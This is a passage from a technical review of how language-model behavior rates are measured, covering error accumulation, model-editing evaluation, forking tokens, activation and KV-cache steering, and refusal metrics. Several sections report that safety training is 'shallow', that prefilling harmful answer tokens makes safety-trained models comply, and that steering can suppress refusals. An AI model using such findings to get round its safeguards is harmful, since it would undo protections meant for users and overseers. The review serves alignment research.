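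However, concentrating errors on a few key tokens doesn't by itself keep long outputs accurate. If a 500-token response has an average error rate of 1% per token and all the errors fall on 9% of the tokens, those 45 key tokens have an error rate of 11.1%. The chance of a correct answer is then 0.5%, slightly worse than the 0.7% for evenly spread errors. If key tokens remain a fixed share of the text, the chance of a correct answer still decays exponentially with length.

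The argument holds only if k, the number of key decisions, grows more slowly than n, the number of tokens. If a task has only 20 key decisions, each with a 1% error rate, and the other tokens are error-free, the chance of success is 82% however long the response is. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that k grows slowly but have not measured it. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark.

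Direct tests have since rejected the constant error rate, but accuracy often fell faster than (1 − e)ⁿ. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on tasks that repeat one operation N times. In the simplest task, the model replaces each letter of a string with the next letter of the alphabet. The researchers counted an output as correct only if every position was right.

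Exponential decay fitted none of their 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed near 100% for short strings and then collapsed around a length that ranged from 7 to 344 steps. One formula that described the collapse was

P(correct) = exp(−β₀ N αᴺ⁻¹)

where β₀ is the initial error rate and α, between 1.003 and 1.10 in their fits, is the factor by which the error rate grows with each added step. With α at 1.03 and β₀ at 0.001, accuracy is 81% at 50 steps and 15% at 100. Independent errors would have left it at 65%. Other curves with a similar shape fitted about as well, so the data support the collapse but not this particular formula.

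*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) likewise found that a constant error rate fits poorly, after testing three models on eight repetitive tasks with about 200,000 prompts. In their account, small errors in attention, which a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens, add up over the input until they cross a threshold and change the output. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number of plausible wrong directions q. When q is 2, accuracy on a task of length c is 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). With r at 0.0001, the formula predicts 98% accuracy at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200.

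In both formulas, accuracy stays level and then drops as tasks get longer, but the formulas differ on very long tasks. Accuracy in Raju and Netrapalli's formula eventually declines as a power of length, which is slower than exponential, while accuracy in Hou and colleagues' formula declines ever faster. The difference is hard to measure because accuracy is already low on such long tasks. Under either formula, a forecast based on the error rate for short outputs would greatly overestimate accuracy on long ones.

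A model's own mistakes can also cause further mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each, named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half its runs were free of errors. The researchers then rewrote the earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This also happened with larger models, but not with versions of Qwen3 that reason before each answer.

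This self-conditioning can't lower the rate of flawless runs, because the model has no mistake of its own to imitate until the run already contains one. Flawless runs became rarer because accuracy fell even when the earlier turns were correct, although the largest models nearly avoided that decline over 100 turns. Self-conditioning matters when a judge counts the errors in a response or checks whether the response recovers from them.

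Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives an upper limit on accumulated error for outputs whose tokens depend only on nearby ones, and a lower limit for outputs with dependencies throughout. These limits can help explain why tasks differ. But dependencies between tokens can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also collapsed in Hou and colleagues' letter task, where no output letter depends on any other.

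Majumdar also shows that a verifier that checks and repairs the output at intervals can limit the error. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) limited error in practice by voting on each move of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. They asked for each move in a separate call with only the information needed for that move, and sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of any other. They also discarded answers with warning signs such as a wrong format.

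If each answer is right with probability p and there is one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p at 99%, a single answer per move would almost certainly fail within the first thousand moves. Requiring a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of completing all the moves without error, and a lead of four gives 99%. Voting works only if errors are largely independent across samples, since a mistake that most samples share would win the vote. It also requires a task that splits into small steps with answers that a program can compare, which is harder for an essay.

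### Model editing under teacher forcing and in free generation

Research on model editing shows how a per-token score can hide errors that build up over a response. Model editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question, without full retraining. Published success rates were close to 100%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They applied one edit at a time and scored each edit in two ways.

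The older evaluation gives the model only the question and uses teacher forcing, so the model predicts each answer token after seeing the correct earlier ones. Generation stops at the length of the correct answer, and the score is the share of tokens that match. The new evaluation adds task instructions to the question, lets the model generate freely until it stops, and uses another language model to judge the answer. On QAEdit, a collection of 19,249 questions the researchers assembled from existing datasets, the average success rate fell from 95.6% to 38.9%. On two established editing benchmarks, it fell from 95.6% to 43.8% and from 96.5% to 55.7%, so the new questions were not the main reason for the drop.

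The two evaluations differ in four ways, including teacher forcing. Yang and colleagues separated these differences in tests on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 questions. The table shows the results for five editing methods as the differences are introduced one after another.

| Evaluation | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older evaluation | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% | 97.1% |
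| With task instructions | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% | 80.5% |
| And free generation | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% | 61.3% |
| And a model as judge | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| And natural stopping | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 34.4% |

Replacing teacher forcing with free generation lowered the mean by 19 points. All these tests used greedy decoding, so if the model's top choice is correct at every position under teacher forcing, free generation of the same length produces exactly the same answer. The scores can therefore differ only for answers with at least one wrong token. Under teacher forcing, the right token replaces the wrong one and later tokens can still earn points, whereas in free generation the model has to continue from its own mistake.

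Suppose an edit is meant to make a model answer "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", with one token per word, but the model's first choice for the first word is still "Illinois". Teacher forcing supplies "Massachusetts", the model then predicts the other three words correctly, and the edit scores 75%. In free generation, the model starts with "Illinois" and names the wrong university.

In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested an unedited Llama 3 model on 2,000 factual questions. Under teacher forcing, the model predicted 37.6% of the reference tokens correctly on questions where its own answer disagreed with the reference answer, and 40.6% where it agreed. The score therefore hardly distinguished facts the model could state from facts it couldn't.

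The extraction studies also use teacher forcing, and it gives them the correct rate because they multiply the token probabilities. One very improbable token therefore brings the product close to zero. The editing score averages over tokens, so getting one token in four wrong lowers it by only a quarter.

The last row of the table shows a different problem. Many edited models gave the right answer and then continued with repetition, irrelevant text or a false statement. The older evaluation cut the output at the length of the correct answer, which removed this extra text. It therefore never tested whether the model would produce the token that ends a complete response.

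How much of the fall comes from each change depends on the order in which the changes are made. Without task instructions, switching to free generation lowered the mean by only 4 points, from 97.1% to 93.1%. With a model as judge, natural stopping then lowered the mean far more, from 90.6% to 29.8%. The success rate of FT-M, a fine-tuning method with a perfect score until then, fell to 20.2%.

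## Is a behavior settled by the first tokens or later in the response?

A behavior is settled once its continuation value is near 0 or 1 and stays there, whatever tokens the model samples next. If this happens at the first token, the next-token distribution there may predict the behavior rate well. If it happens 300 tokens later, the first-token distribution may be almost irrelevant to the rate. Researchers can locate the point by sampling many continuations from each of several successive positions in a response and recording whether each continuation shows the behavior.

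### Tracing outcomes along a response

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) developed a method for testing how the token at each position affects the final answer, and applied it to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. They generated one response, called the base path. At each position, they replaced the original token with each alternative the model considered reasonably probable, and sampled a batch of continuations from each. Another language model then extracted the final answer from each continuation.

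The outcome distribution o_{t,w} gives the share of each final answer when the model continues after token w at position t. Averaging these distributions over w, weighted by the next-token probabilities, gives o_t, the distribution of final answers when the model continues from just before position t. For a behavior that is either present or absent, o_{t,w} reduces to the continuation value V(h, w), and o_t reduces to V(h).

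On one question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until token 34, when the distribution suddenly shifted to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Bigelow and colleagues call a token like this a forking token. Some forking tokens were content words, but others were punctuation marks or a choice between "that" and "who". Looking only at the last tokens of a response would miss these shifts, because the answer is nearly certain by then.

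To find forks automatically, the researchers reduce oₜ to a single curve, its distance from the starting distribution, and fit that curve with straight segments separated by sudden changes. They count a response as containing a change if at least one change is more than nine times as probable as none. To account for forks that the base path didn't take, they separately add up, at each position, the probability of the tokens that would have shifted the outcome distribution by more than a set amount.

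The more probable a token is, the less it can move the continuation value. V(h) is an average over the possible next tokens, so a token with probability p can change it by at most 1 − p. A token with a probability of 99% can move the value by at most one percentage point, and a jump of 40 points requires a token with a probability of 60% or less. Even when the model is uncertain about the next token, though, the choice may not change the value much, since the alternatives may be synonyms.

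The method requires a lot of sampling. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) used nearly 1.8 billion tokens to trace responses to 100 multiple-choice questions in two 8-billion-parameter models. They sampled 200 continuations for each alternative token, and 1,000 on two of the questions. They did this at every token in an ordinary chat model and at every sentence in a reasoning model.

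With about 20 continuations, the curves were so jagged that almost any token might have seemed important. With hundreds, they stayed flat or drifted slowly and changed sharply at only a few positions, the forking points. The differences between repeated estimates shrank almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, as pure sampling error would. Most of the apparent sensitivity to other tokens was therefore noise.

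Because neighboring positions have nearly the same outcome distribution, their samples can be pooled. *Forking Fast* uses a statistical model to find the sudden changes, or forks, and averages neighboring positions between them. When the researchers sampled at every fourth token, this smoothing made 5 continuations about as accurate as 25 unsmoothed ones, and 30 about as accurate as 100. Overall, they estimated that the method needed about 15 times fewer samples within stable stretches, and about 4 times fewer if forks had to be located just as accurately. But smoothing stopped helping near forks that moved the distribution by 15 points or more, and sampling only every 16 tokens mostly missed the forks. The responses were short and ended in one of a few fixed answers, so forks may be more common in open-ended text.

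An intervention could still change the outcome at a position where the curve is flat. *Forking Fast* leaves out tokens with a probability below 5%, so if a model opens with a refusal 97% of the time, its curve is flat from the start. An intervention that made other openers probable could change the outcome completely.

The model may also reach a decision before the text shows it. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines answer onset as the first token at which a program can determine the answer from the text. Commitment time is the earliest position before onset at which the model's preferred answer matches the eventual one by a sufficient margin and does not change afterward. The lead is the number of tokens between the two, which is how late we would place the decision if we dated it from the text alone.

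### Evidence for early settlement

Refusal is the best-known example of a behavior that the first tokens settle. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their safety-trained chat versions. They measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position:

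D(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a) · log(p(a)/q(a))

Here p is the distribution of the safety-trained model and q that of the base model. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical, and it is large if p gives high probability to tokens that are improbable under q. If one model begins with "I" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, and the other does the reverse, the divergence is 1.76. If the splits are 50–50 and 60–40, it is 0.02.

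The researchers took 330 harmful requests, each with a fixed harmful answer, and used teacher forcing to compute the divergence at each token of the answer. It was much higher at the first few tokens than later. They call this pattern shallow safety alignment, because safety training had mainly changed how responses begin. The chat version of Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its responses to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

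They then made the base models, which had no safety training, begin each response with a refusal phrase and continue freely. The table shows the share of responses that a judge found harmful.

| Base model | No forced opening | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 14.4% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 14.1% | 3.9% | 1.0% |

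These percentages are continuation values for harmful output. Ordinary text rarely continues "I apologize, but I cannot" with compliance, so a base model already tends to complete the refusal. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect just by making such openers likely. Conversely, the safety-trained models produced harmful output more than half the time when the response already contained several tokens of a harmful answer, and almost never without them.

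The forced openings are stronger evidence than the KL divergence. Qi and colleagues computed the divergence on harmful answers that a safety-trained model would rarely write, whereas a change in behavior rate depends on the prefixes that the changed model actually produces. Like total variation distance, KL divergence also does not measure whether a change matters for the behavior.

Whether a model reasons before answering can also depend on its first tokens. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) examines Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics. Without steering, the model's most probable first tokens were mostly numbers and symbols, the start of a direct answer. The researchers steered the model at a single step and varied which step. Steering only the top feature, an internal direction associated with reasoning, had almost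 no effect when applied after the first step. With ten features, the effect faded more gradually as steering was applied later. Some unsteered responses ended after about three tokens, so a later intervention had little left to change.

### Training that moves the decision

Training can make alignment less shallow. Qi and colleagues trained a model on responses that began harmfully and then turned into refusals. This increased its divergence from the base model at later token positions and often made its safety behavior more robust.

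The chain of thought that a reasoning model writes before its reply may settle its behavior. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) sampled five chains for each of 1,946 requests and five replies for each chain. They scored each reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). In all four models they tested, scores varied much less among replies that followed the same chain than among all replies to the same request. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the average standard deviation among replies that followed the same chain was 0.003.

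To find where in the chain the decision formed, they took 32 requests for which different chains led to opposite outcomes and resampled after every sentence. In a version of Llama 8B trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1, the variation in outcomes fell sharply near the start, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B it fell gradually over the chain. GPT-OSS-20B was explicitly trained to reason about safety policies, which may explain the difference, but the models differ in other ways too.

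The first token may not settle the outcome even when the first sentence does. For one request, Yamaguchi and colleagues tried five opening sentences with similar meanings and sampled 15 responses after each. The average compliance score ranged from 0.00 to 0.98 across the five openings. Because all five began with "Okay, so", the probabilities of those words could not have distinguished them.

In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately moved the decision by training two models with 8 billion parameters to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a label such as COMPLY or REFUSE, and then the reply. The KL divergence between the trained and original models was spread over the early positions, peaked around where the label usually appears, and then faded. But they computed it on fixed text from the original model, which writes neither an assessment nor a label.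 The peak therefore matches the label only in token position, so it is weak evidence about the decision itself.

Ma and colleagues' intervention is more convincing. In 104 harmful conversations, they replaced the assessment and label with text ending in a label they chose, then let the model write the reply. The untrained versions always replied safely after REFUSE but became far less safe after COMPLY. The trained versions remained much safer than the untrained ones after COMPLY. Before training, then, the label largely determined whether the reply was safe. Training changed which label the model chose and also made the reply safer when the label was wrong.

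Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) also train models' reasoning in *SAVeR²*. They reward models for assessing a request's safety in the chain of thought and for replying consistently with that assessment. One 7-billion-parameter model's benchmark score for safe reasoning rose from 24.6% to 77.9%.

### Interventions that look the same at the first token

Suppose three interventions each raise the chance that a response begins with "Sorry" from 10% to 90%. One edits the logits at the first position, another edits an activation at the last prompt token, and the third steers at every position. A first-token measurement gives the same result for all three, but their effects on the rest of the response differ.

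In each attention layer of a transformer, every token has a key and a value, both vectors computed from its activation. The model compares a later token's query vector with the keys of earlier tokens to determine how much weight each one gets, then takes the weighted average of their values. The program stores the keys and values in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Editing the activation at one position changes that position's keys and values in the layers above, and these altered entries stay in the cache for the whole response.

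| Intervention | Routes by which it affects later tokens |
|---|---|
| Changing only the sampled token | The generated text |
| Editing activations at one position | The generated text and the cached keys and values |
| Editing activations at every position | The generated text, the cached keys and values, and a new edit at each step |

Forcing an opener, as Kim and No did with mathematics problems, changes only the sampled token. The unmodified model computes that token's keys and values, so the original continuation values still apply. After an activation edit, the original continuation values may not apply, even if the edit has ended.

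In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned three models of up to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks. They then gave the original model the fine-tuned model's cache for the prompt and had the original model choose every token of the response. Habits such as always answering in German mostly transferred. Dispositions such as flattery also transferred to a substantial degree, although flattery transferred better when the cache for the response tokens also came from the fine-tuned model. Skills such as extracting data into a fixed format generally did not transfer.

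Most of the effect came from a few positions, especially in the system prompt and the formatting tokens around the user's message. Leaving out just the last prompt token made a large difference for dispositions. Conversely, giving the original model's cache to the fine-tuned model removed most of the habits and dispositions. Models trained with full fine-tuning or a higher learning rate seemed to depend less on the cache.

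Researchers can also edit the cache directly. To make small models reason step by step, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, 2025) added vectors to the keys and values of one prompt position, once, before generation began. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 74.3% to 79.3% on science questions but fell from 68.5% to 67.2% on grade-school mathematics. Belitsky and colleagues argue that steering at every step is less stable because each edit passes through later layers and into later tokens, where it combines with further edits.

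The effect of a given steering strength therefore depends on which tokens are steered. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used strengths up to 50 on a Gemma model when steering only the last prompt token, but only up to 3 when steering every token of the prompt and response. Comparing positions at a fixed strength would confuse the effect of position with the effect of strength.

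Steering at every token is often unnecessary. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steered a random fraction of tokens to reduce toxicity or induce an emotion. This recovered most of the effect of steering every token and harmed fluency less. The best steering strength was higher when a smaller fraction of tokens was steered.

Steering more often can also make results worse. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) compares steering before the first arithmetic step with steering before every step, on 512 problems. Steering before every step changed more outcomes, but most of the additional changes were for the worse.

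### Prefix Steering

*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) compares short and full steering. The short method, Prefix Steering, starts at the last prompt token and stops after a set number of tokens. A one-token span edits only the last prompt token, while a five-token span also edits the first four tokens of the response. Full steering starts at the same place and continues to the end of the response.

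The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. Three of the five tasks were to reply safely to harmful requests, to respond with positive sentiment and to respond politely. The other two were to solve a mathematics problem, with the final answer in a box for one task and in plain text for the other. Another language model judged whether each response met the requirement. To measure side effects, the researchers recorded accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, for the first three tasks and on the mathematics problems for the other two.

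The steering direction was again a difference between average activations, this time at the last prompt token. The researchers either added this vector to the activation or rotated the activation toward it without changing its length. They tuned the strength on separate examples, choosing the one that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered accuracy.

Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control of full steering and preserved more accuracy, though full steering gave more control in some cases. On OLMo 3 7B, steering five tokens gave stronger control than steering one but generally preserved less accuracy. Adding an instruction to the prompt worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control over safety and plain-text answers.

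The format tasks are the most surprising, because the format appears only at the end of the response, after the reasoning. These responses could be up to 4,096 tokens long, yet an edit to the last prompt token could still affect how the model wrote its final answer.

Part of the explanation for why one strong edit can replace many weak ones comes from attention. If steering adds λr to the activations at several positions, their combined contribution to an attention head's output is proportional to λ times the total attention weight on those positions. An edit at a single position makes the same contribution if its strength is

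β = λ × (total attention weight on the steered positions) / (attention weight on the single position)

This assumes that the edit leaves the attention weights unchanged. If the last prompt token receives a tenth of the total attention that goes to 128 steered positions, a strength of 1 at that token matches a strength of 0.1 at all of them. In a test on OLMo 3 7B, the strength from this formula gave the closest match among those tried. But the formula matches only the attention output at one step. Repeated edits also change later activations, so the strength it gives may not be the best for controlling behavior.

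Zhu and Zhu offer two possible explanations for the lasting effect. The edit may create a persistent internal state, something like a belief about what kind of response this is, that guides the rest of generation. Or it may change the first few words, which then influence the rest as context. In one example, steering only the last prompt token led the model to write "Sorry" and continue with a refusal. Both explanations fit this result, and their experiments do not distinguish between them.

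If a one-token edit works only through the generated text, the edited and unedited models continue any given opening in the same way. The later terms in the exact formula for changes at many positions are then all zero, and the first-token probabilities and original continuation values are enough to calculate the new behavior rate. If the edit also works through the cache, this calculation leaves out its later effects.

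One way to test whether the first tokens settle a behavior would be to give the unsteered model the openings of steered responses. If the behavior follows as often as it does with steering, the opening text is enough to produce it. In related work on fine-tuned models, Loos and Eberle found that, for several habits and dispositions, giving the original model the fine-tuned model's prompt cache moved its next-token distributions toward those of the fine-tuned model. They compared the distributions on identical text, so differences in wording could not explain the result. This shows that stored internal state can have a lasting effect. However, they replaced the cache for many tokens, so a single steering vector may not work the same way.

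All of Zhu and Zhu's results come from greedy decoding, so the effects on sampled behavior rates could be larger or smaller.

### When a first-token measurement should work

A first-token measurement should predict a behavior rate well if different openers lead to very different outcomes and the intervention works mainly by changing which opener the model produces. Refusal in the 2024 chat models nearly meets both conditions, if the researcher tracks the right refusal openers.

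How far the first token settles a behavior in the original model can be expressed as a share of the variation in outcomes:

share settled = Σₐ p(a) · (V(a) − R)² / (R · (1 − R))

R is the behavior rate, as before, and the sum runs over the possible openers. The share is 1 if every opener fully determines whether the behavior occurs, and 0 if all openers have the same continuation value. In the earlier example with "I", "Sure" and "Here", the share is 69% when "I" leads to a refusal 90% of the time, but 21% when it does so half the time. Estimating the continuation values from a few samples will overstate the share, because sampling noise makes equivalent openers look different.

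Even a high share doesn't guarantee a good prediction, because it describes the unmodified model. An intervention may favor openers that were previously too rare to affect the share, and steering at every position can also change the continuation values.

The measurement should fail if the model decides late, as GPT-OSS-20B did on many of the requests that Yamaguchi and colleagues traced. It should also fail if the model repeatedly makes the same kind of decision, such as whether to check its work again. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B away from such checks by adding a vector at paragraph breaks in its reasoning. The steering never began before the 256th generated token, so it had no effect on the first-token distribution. It still cut generated tokens by 45.8% on the full GSM8K test, while accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points. To see this effect in next-token probabilities,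 a researcher would have to measure them at the paragraph breaks, where the model either begins another check or moves on.

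## Which first tokens should be tracked?

Any first-token measurement of refusal depends on which openings the researcher counts as the start of a refusal. A poor choice can hide a large change in behavior or suggest one that didn't happen. Several groups have compared refusal openings with judgments of full responses, so refusal is a good case for working out which first tokens to track.

### The refusal metric

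The refusal metric of Arditi and colleagues is the log-odds of the summed probability of a tracked token set, with a separate set for each model family:

s = Σ p(t), summed over the tracked tokens

refusal metric = log(s / (1 − s))

| Model family | Tracked first tokens | Token numbers | Typical refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Chat | "I", "As" | 40, 2121 | "I'm sorry", "As an AI" |
| Gemma IT | "I" | 235285 | "I cannot" |
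| Yi Chat | "I" | 59597 | "I'm sorry" |
| Llama-2 Chat | "I" | 306 | "I cannot" |
| Llama-3 Instruct | "I" | 40 | "I cannot" |

Arditi and colleagues chose the token sets based on how each model usually began its refusals. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, they averaged the next-token probabilities over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and found that the probability of "I" alone separated the two groups. This shows that the metric separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, but not necessarily refusals from other responses.

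They used the metric to compare candidate steering directions on small validation sets, which took about an hour for the largest models. They calculated their published refusal rates from full responses, so an error in the metric could have led them to choose a worse direction but would not have made those rates wrong. They also used the metric to filter prompts, dropping harmful ones that scored below 0 (a combined probability under 50%) and harmless ones that scored above 0. This filter would remove a harmful prompt that the model refuses with "Unfortunately" and a harmless one that it answers with "I can do that", so the metric would look more accurate on the remaining prompts than on the full set.

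### From a tracked set to a refusal rate

Let v₁ be the average continuation value for refusal after a tracked opening, and v₀ the average after any other opening. The refusal rate is then

R = s · v₁ + (1 − s) · v₀

If an intervention changes s to s′ and leaves both averages as they were, the refusal rate changes by

R′ − R = (s′ − s) · (v₁ − v₀)

With a perfect set, v₁ is 1 and v₀ is 0, so the rate changes exactly as much as s does. If v₁ is 0.9 and v₀ is 0.1, a 50-point fall in s lowers the refusal rate by 40 points. A tracked set can fail because v₁ and v₀ are too close or because the intervention changes them.

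### Testing "I can't" against judged responses

In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) tracked a three-token opening, "I can't", in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using teacher forcing to compute its probability. To test it, they generated responses to 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and labeled each response with help from another language model and human reviewers. Llama refused 32.0% of the prompts.

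About 88% of the refusals began with "I can't". However, when the researchers used the log probability of that opening to separate refusals from other responses in a balanced sample, the AUROC was only 0.764. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen refusal scores higher than a randomly chosen non-refusal, with ties counting as half. It ranges from 0.5 for random guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Here, the non-refusal scored higher in about 24% of pairs.

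Both figures can be right because the 88% describes only refusals, and it would be the same even if many other responses also had a high probability of "I can't". The 12% of refusals with other openings can't explain the low AUROC by themselves. If they all ranked below every non-refusal and the other 88% ranked above every non-refusal, the AUROC would still be 0.88. So if coverage was similar in the balanced sample, some refusals that did begin with "I can't" must have scored below some non-refusals.

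One possible reason is that some responses begin with "I can't" and then help anyway, as in "I can't see your contract, but here is what to look for." Another is chance, if the model sampled its responses. Suppose "I can't" has a probability of 50% on every prompt and the model refuses exactly when it begins that way. The AUROC is then 0.5 because all prompts have the same score, but the score still gives the correct expected refusal rate. A low AUROC is therefore a problem for predicting which prompts a model will refuse, but not necessarily for predicting the overall rate.

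The reverse can happen too. Dividing every score by ten would leave the AUROC unchanged and make the predicted rate ten times too low.

Habibi and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 200 examples. Half were refusals of harmful requests, each edited to begin with "I can't provide this." They computed the probability of "I can't" on 5,000 prompts and had a language model judge short responses to 200 of them. The table's figures for harmless prompts are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

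| Prompts | Measure | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Mean probability of "I can't" | 63.1% | 98.3% | +35.2 |
| Harmful | Judged refusals | 74% | 97% | +23 |
| Harmless | Mean probability of "I can't" | 0.6% | 29.7% | +29.1 |
| Harmless | Judged refusals | 4% | 38% | +34 |

On harmful prompts, the probability of the opening rose about one and a half times as much as the refusal rate. The training examples probably taught the model this exact wording, so it began answering "I can't" to some requests it had already been refusing in other words. On harmless prompts, the probability of the opening rose less than the refusal rate, but a difference of 5 points is within the sampling error for 100 prompts.

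### Where tracked sets go wrong

The most obvious error is to track a token that opens both behaviors, such as "I", which lowers v₁. Tracking a longer opening usually helps, because the next word or two often distinguish the behaviors.

Leaving out a common opening raises v₀. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studied how models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters respond to factual questions they can't answer. When Qwen3-1.7B declined, it nearly always began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and its second most common opening was "There". The set containing only "I", which Arditi and colleagues used for four model families, would have missed nearly all of these refusals. So the right set depends on both the model and why it is refusing.

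Spelling variants are easy to overlook. A vocabulary usually has separate tokens for the same word with and without a capital letter or a leading space. Kazei's set contained several forms of "as" and "there", along with Chinese equivalents of "as". Habibi and colleagues had to add the probabilities of two token sequences for "I can't", because the straight and curly apostrophes have different tokens. Spelling variants can also cause a judge that matches fixed phrases to miss refusals.

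Copying a set of first tokens from one model to another can fail in several ways. The token ID for "I" is 40 in Llama-3 but 306 in Llama-2. Published IDs can also be wrong, as in a figure caption by Arditi and colleagues that gives Gemma's token as 234285 instead of 235285. Refusal wording can also change between versions. Llama-3 models typically refused with "I cannot", while the later Llama-3.2-3B mostly used "I can't". Tracking the single token "I" would cover both, but a longer opening chosen for one would fail on the other.

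With reasoning models, the researcher must also decide which token counts as the first. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) tested six Qwen models that reason before answering. It measured how much more MLP layers raised the scores of refusal tokens, relative to compliance tokens, for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. The difference was small throughout the reasoning and then jumped just before the first token of the visible answer. Measuring at that point requires generating the reasoning first, which may already have determined the outcome, as Yamaguchi and colleagues found for GPT-OSS-20B.

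### When the wording and the behavior change separately

An intervention can produce refusal openings without producing refusals. Kazei steered Qwen3-1.7B once, at the last prompt token, along a direction associated with refusing. The table shows results for 30 questions that the model had originally answered wrongly and 30 that it had refused. Strength is measured relative to the typical length of the activation vector, and negative values steer away from refusal.

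| Original response | Steering strength | Tracked opening | Judged refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong answer | 0.3 | 50% | 13% |
| Wrong answer | 0.9 | 97% | 30% |
| Wrong answer | 1.8 | 100% | 30% |
| Refusal | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal | −0.3 | 23% | 40% |
| Refusal | −1.2 | 0% | 17% |

At a strength of 0.9, steering raised the share of tracked openings among the wrong answers by 87 percentage points but raised refusals by only 30. Most of these responses began as if to refuse and then answered anyway. On questions the model had originally answered correctly, the strongest steering produced a tracked opening every time, but 53% of the responses still gave the right answer.

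Forcing the first token to be "As" on the same 30 wrong-answer questions, without steering, led the model to refuse 37% of the time. On the questions it refused by itself, the model had always refused after a tracked opening. A researcher who estimated v₁ on those questions would therefore have put it near 100%, far too high for the questions where the intervention had most of its effect. With 30 questions per group, the standard error of a 30% rate is about 8 points, much smaller than the gap between 37% and 100%.

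The result also depends on the model and the strength of the push. In Gemma 2 2B, a very strong push turned 87% of the wrong answers into refusals, while weaker pushes turned only 30% to 40%.

The row for −0.3 shows the opposite error, where the first-token measurement overstated the drop in refusals. Only 23% of responses still began with a tracked opening, but the judge counted 40% as refusals, so some refusals must have begun another way.

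Judging whether a full response is a refusal can be difficult too. Arditi and colleagues describe a modified model that, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, used no refusal phrase but explained that the Earth is round. Whether that counts as a refusal depends on the judge's instructions, so no set of first tokens can match every judge's labels.

### Comparing the measures

A researcher can choose among several measures, most of which need no sampling.

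| Measure | Computation per prompt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference between two tokens, such as "I" and "Sure" | One forward pass | Ignores all other openings |
| Log-odds of a summed set | One forward pass | Depends on v₁ and v₀ |
| Log ratio of a refusal set to a compliance set | One forward pass | Ignores openings in neither set |
| Probability of a multi-token opening | One forward pass per wording | Misses other wordings |
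| Share of sampled responses that are refusals | Many generated responses | Sampling noise |

Weng and colleagues used the log ratio of the probability of refusal tokens to that of compliance tokens. If refusal tokens have a combined probability of 1% and compliance tokens 0.1%, this ratio is 2.3, which looks like a strong tendency to refuse even though 98.9% of the probability is on other tokens. The log-odds of the refusal set would be −4.6. The ratio is still useful for studying how parts of a model favor one set over the other. To check that the effect was specific to refusal, Weng and colleagues repeated the measurement with 16 matched control vocabularies. In the instruction-tuned models, the MLP layers raised the refusal vocabulary about 4.2 times as much as the median control, compared with 1.1 times in the base models.

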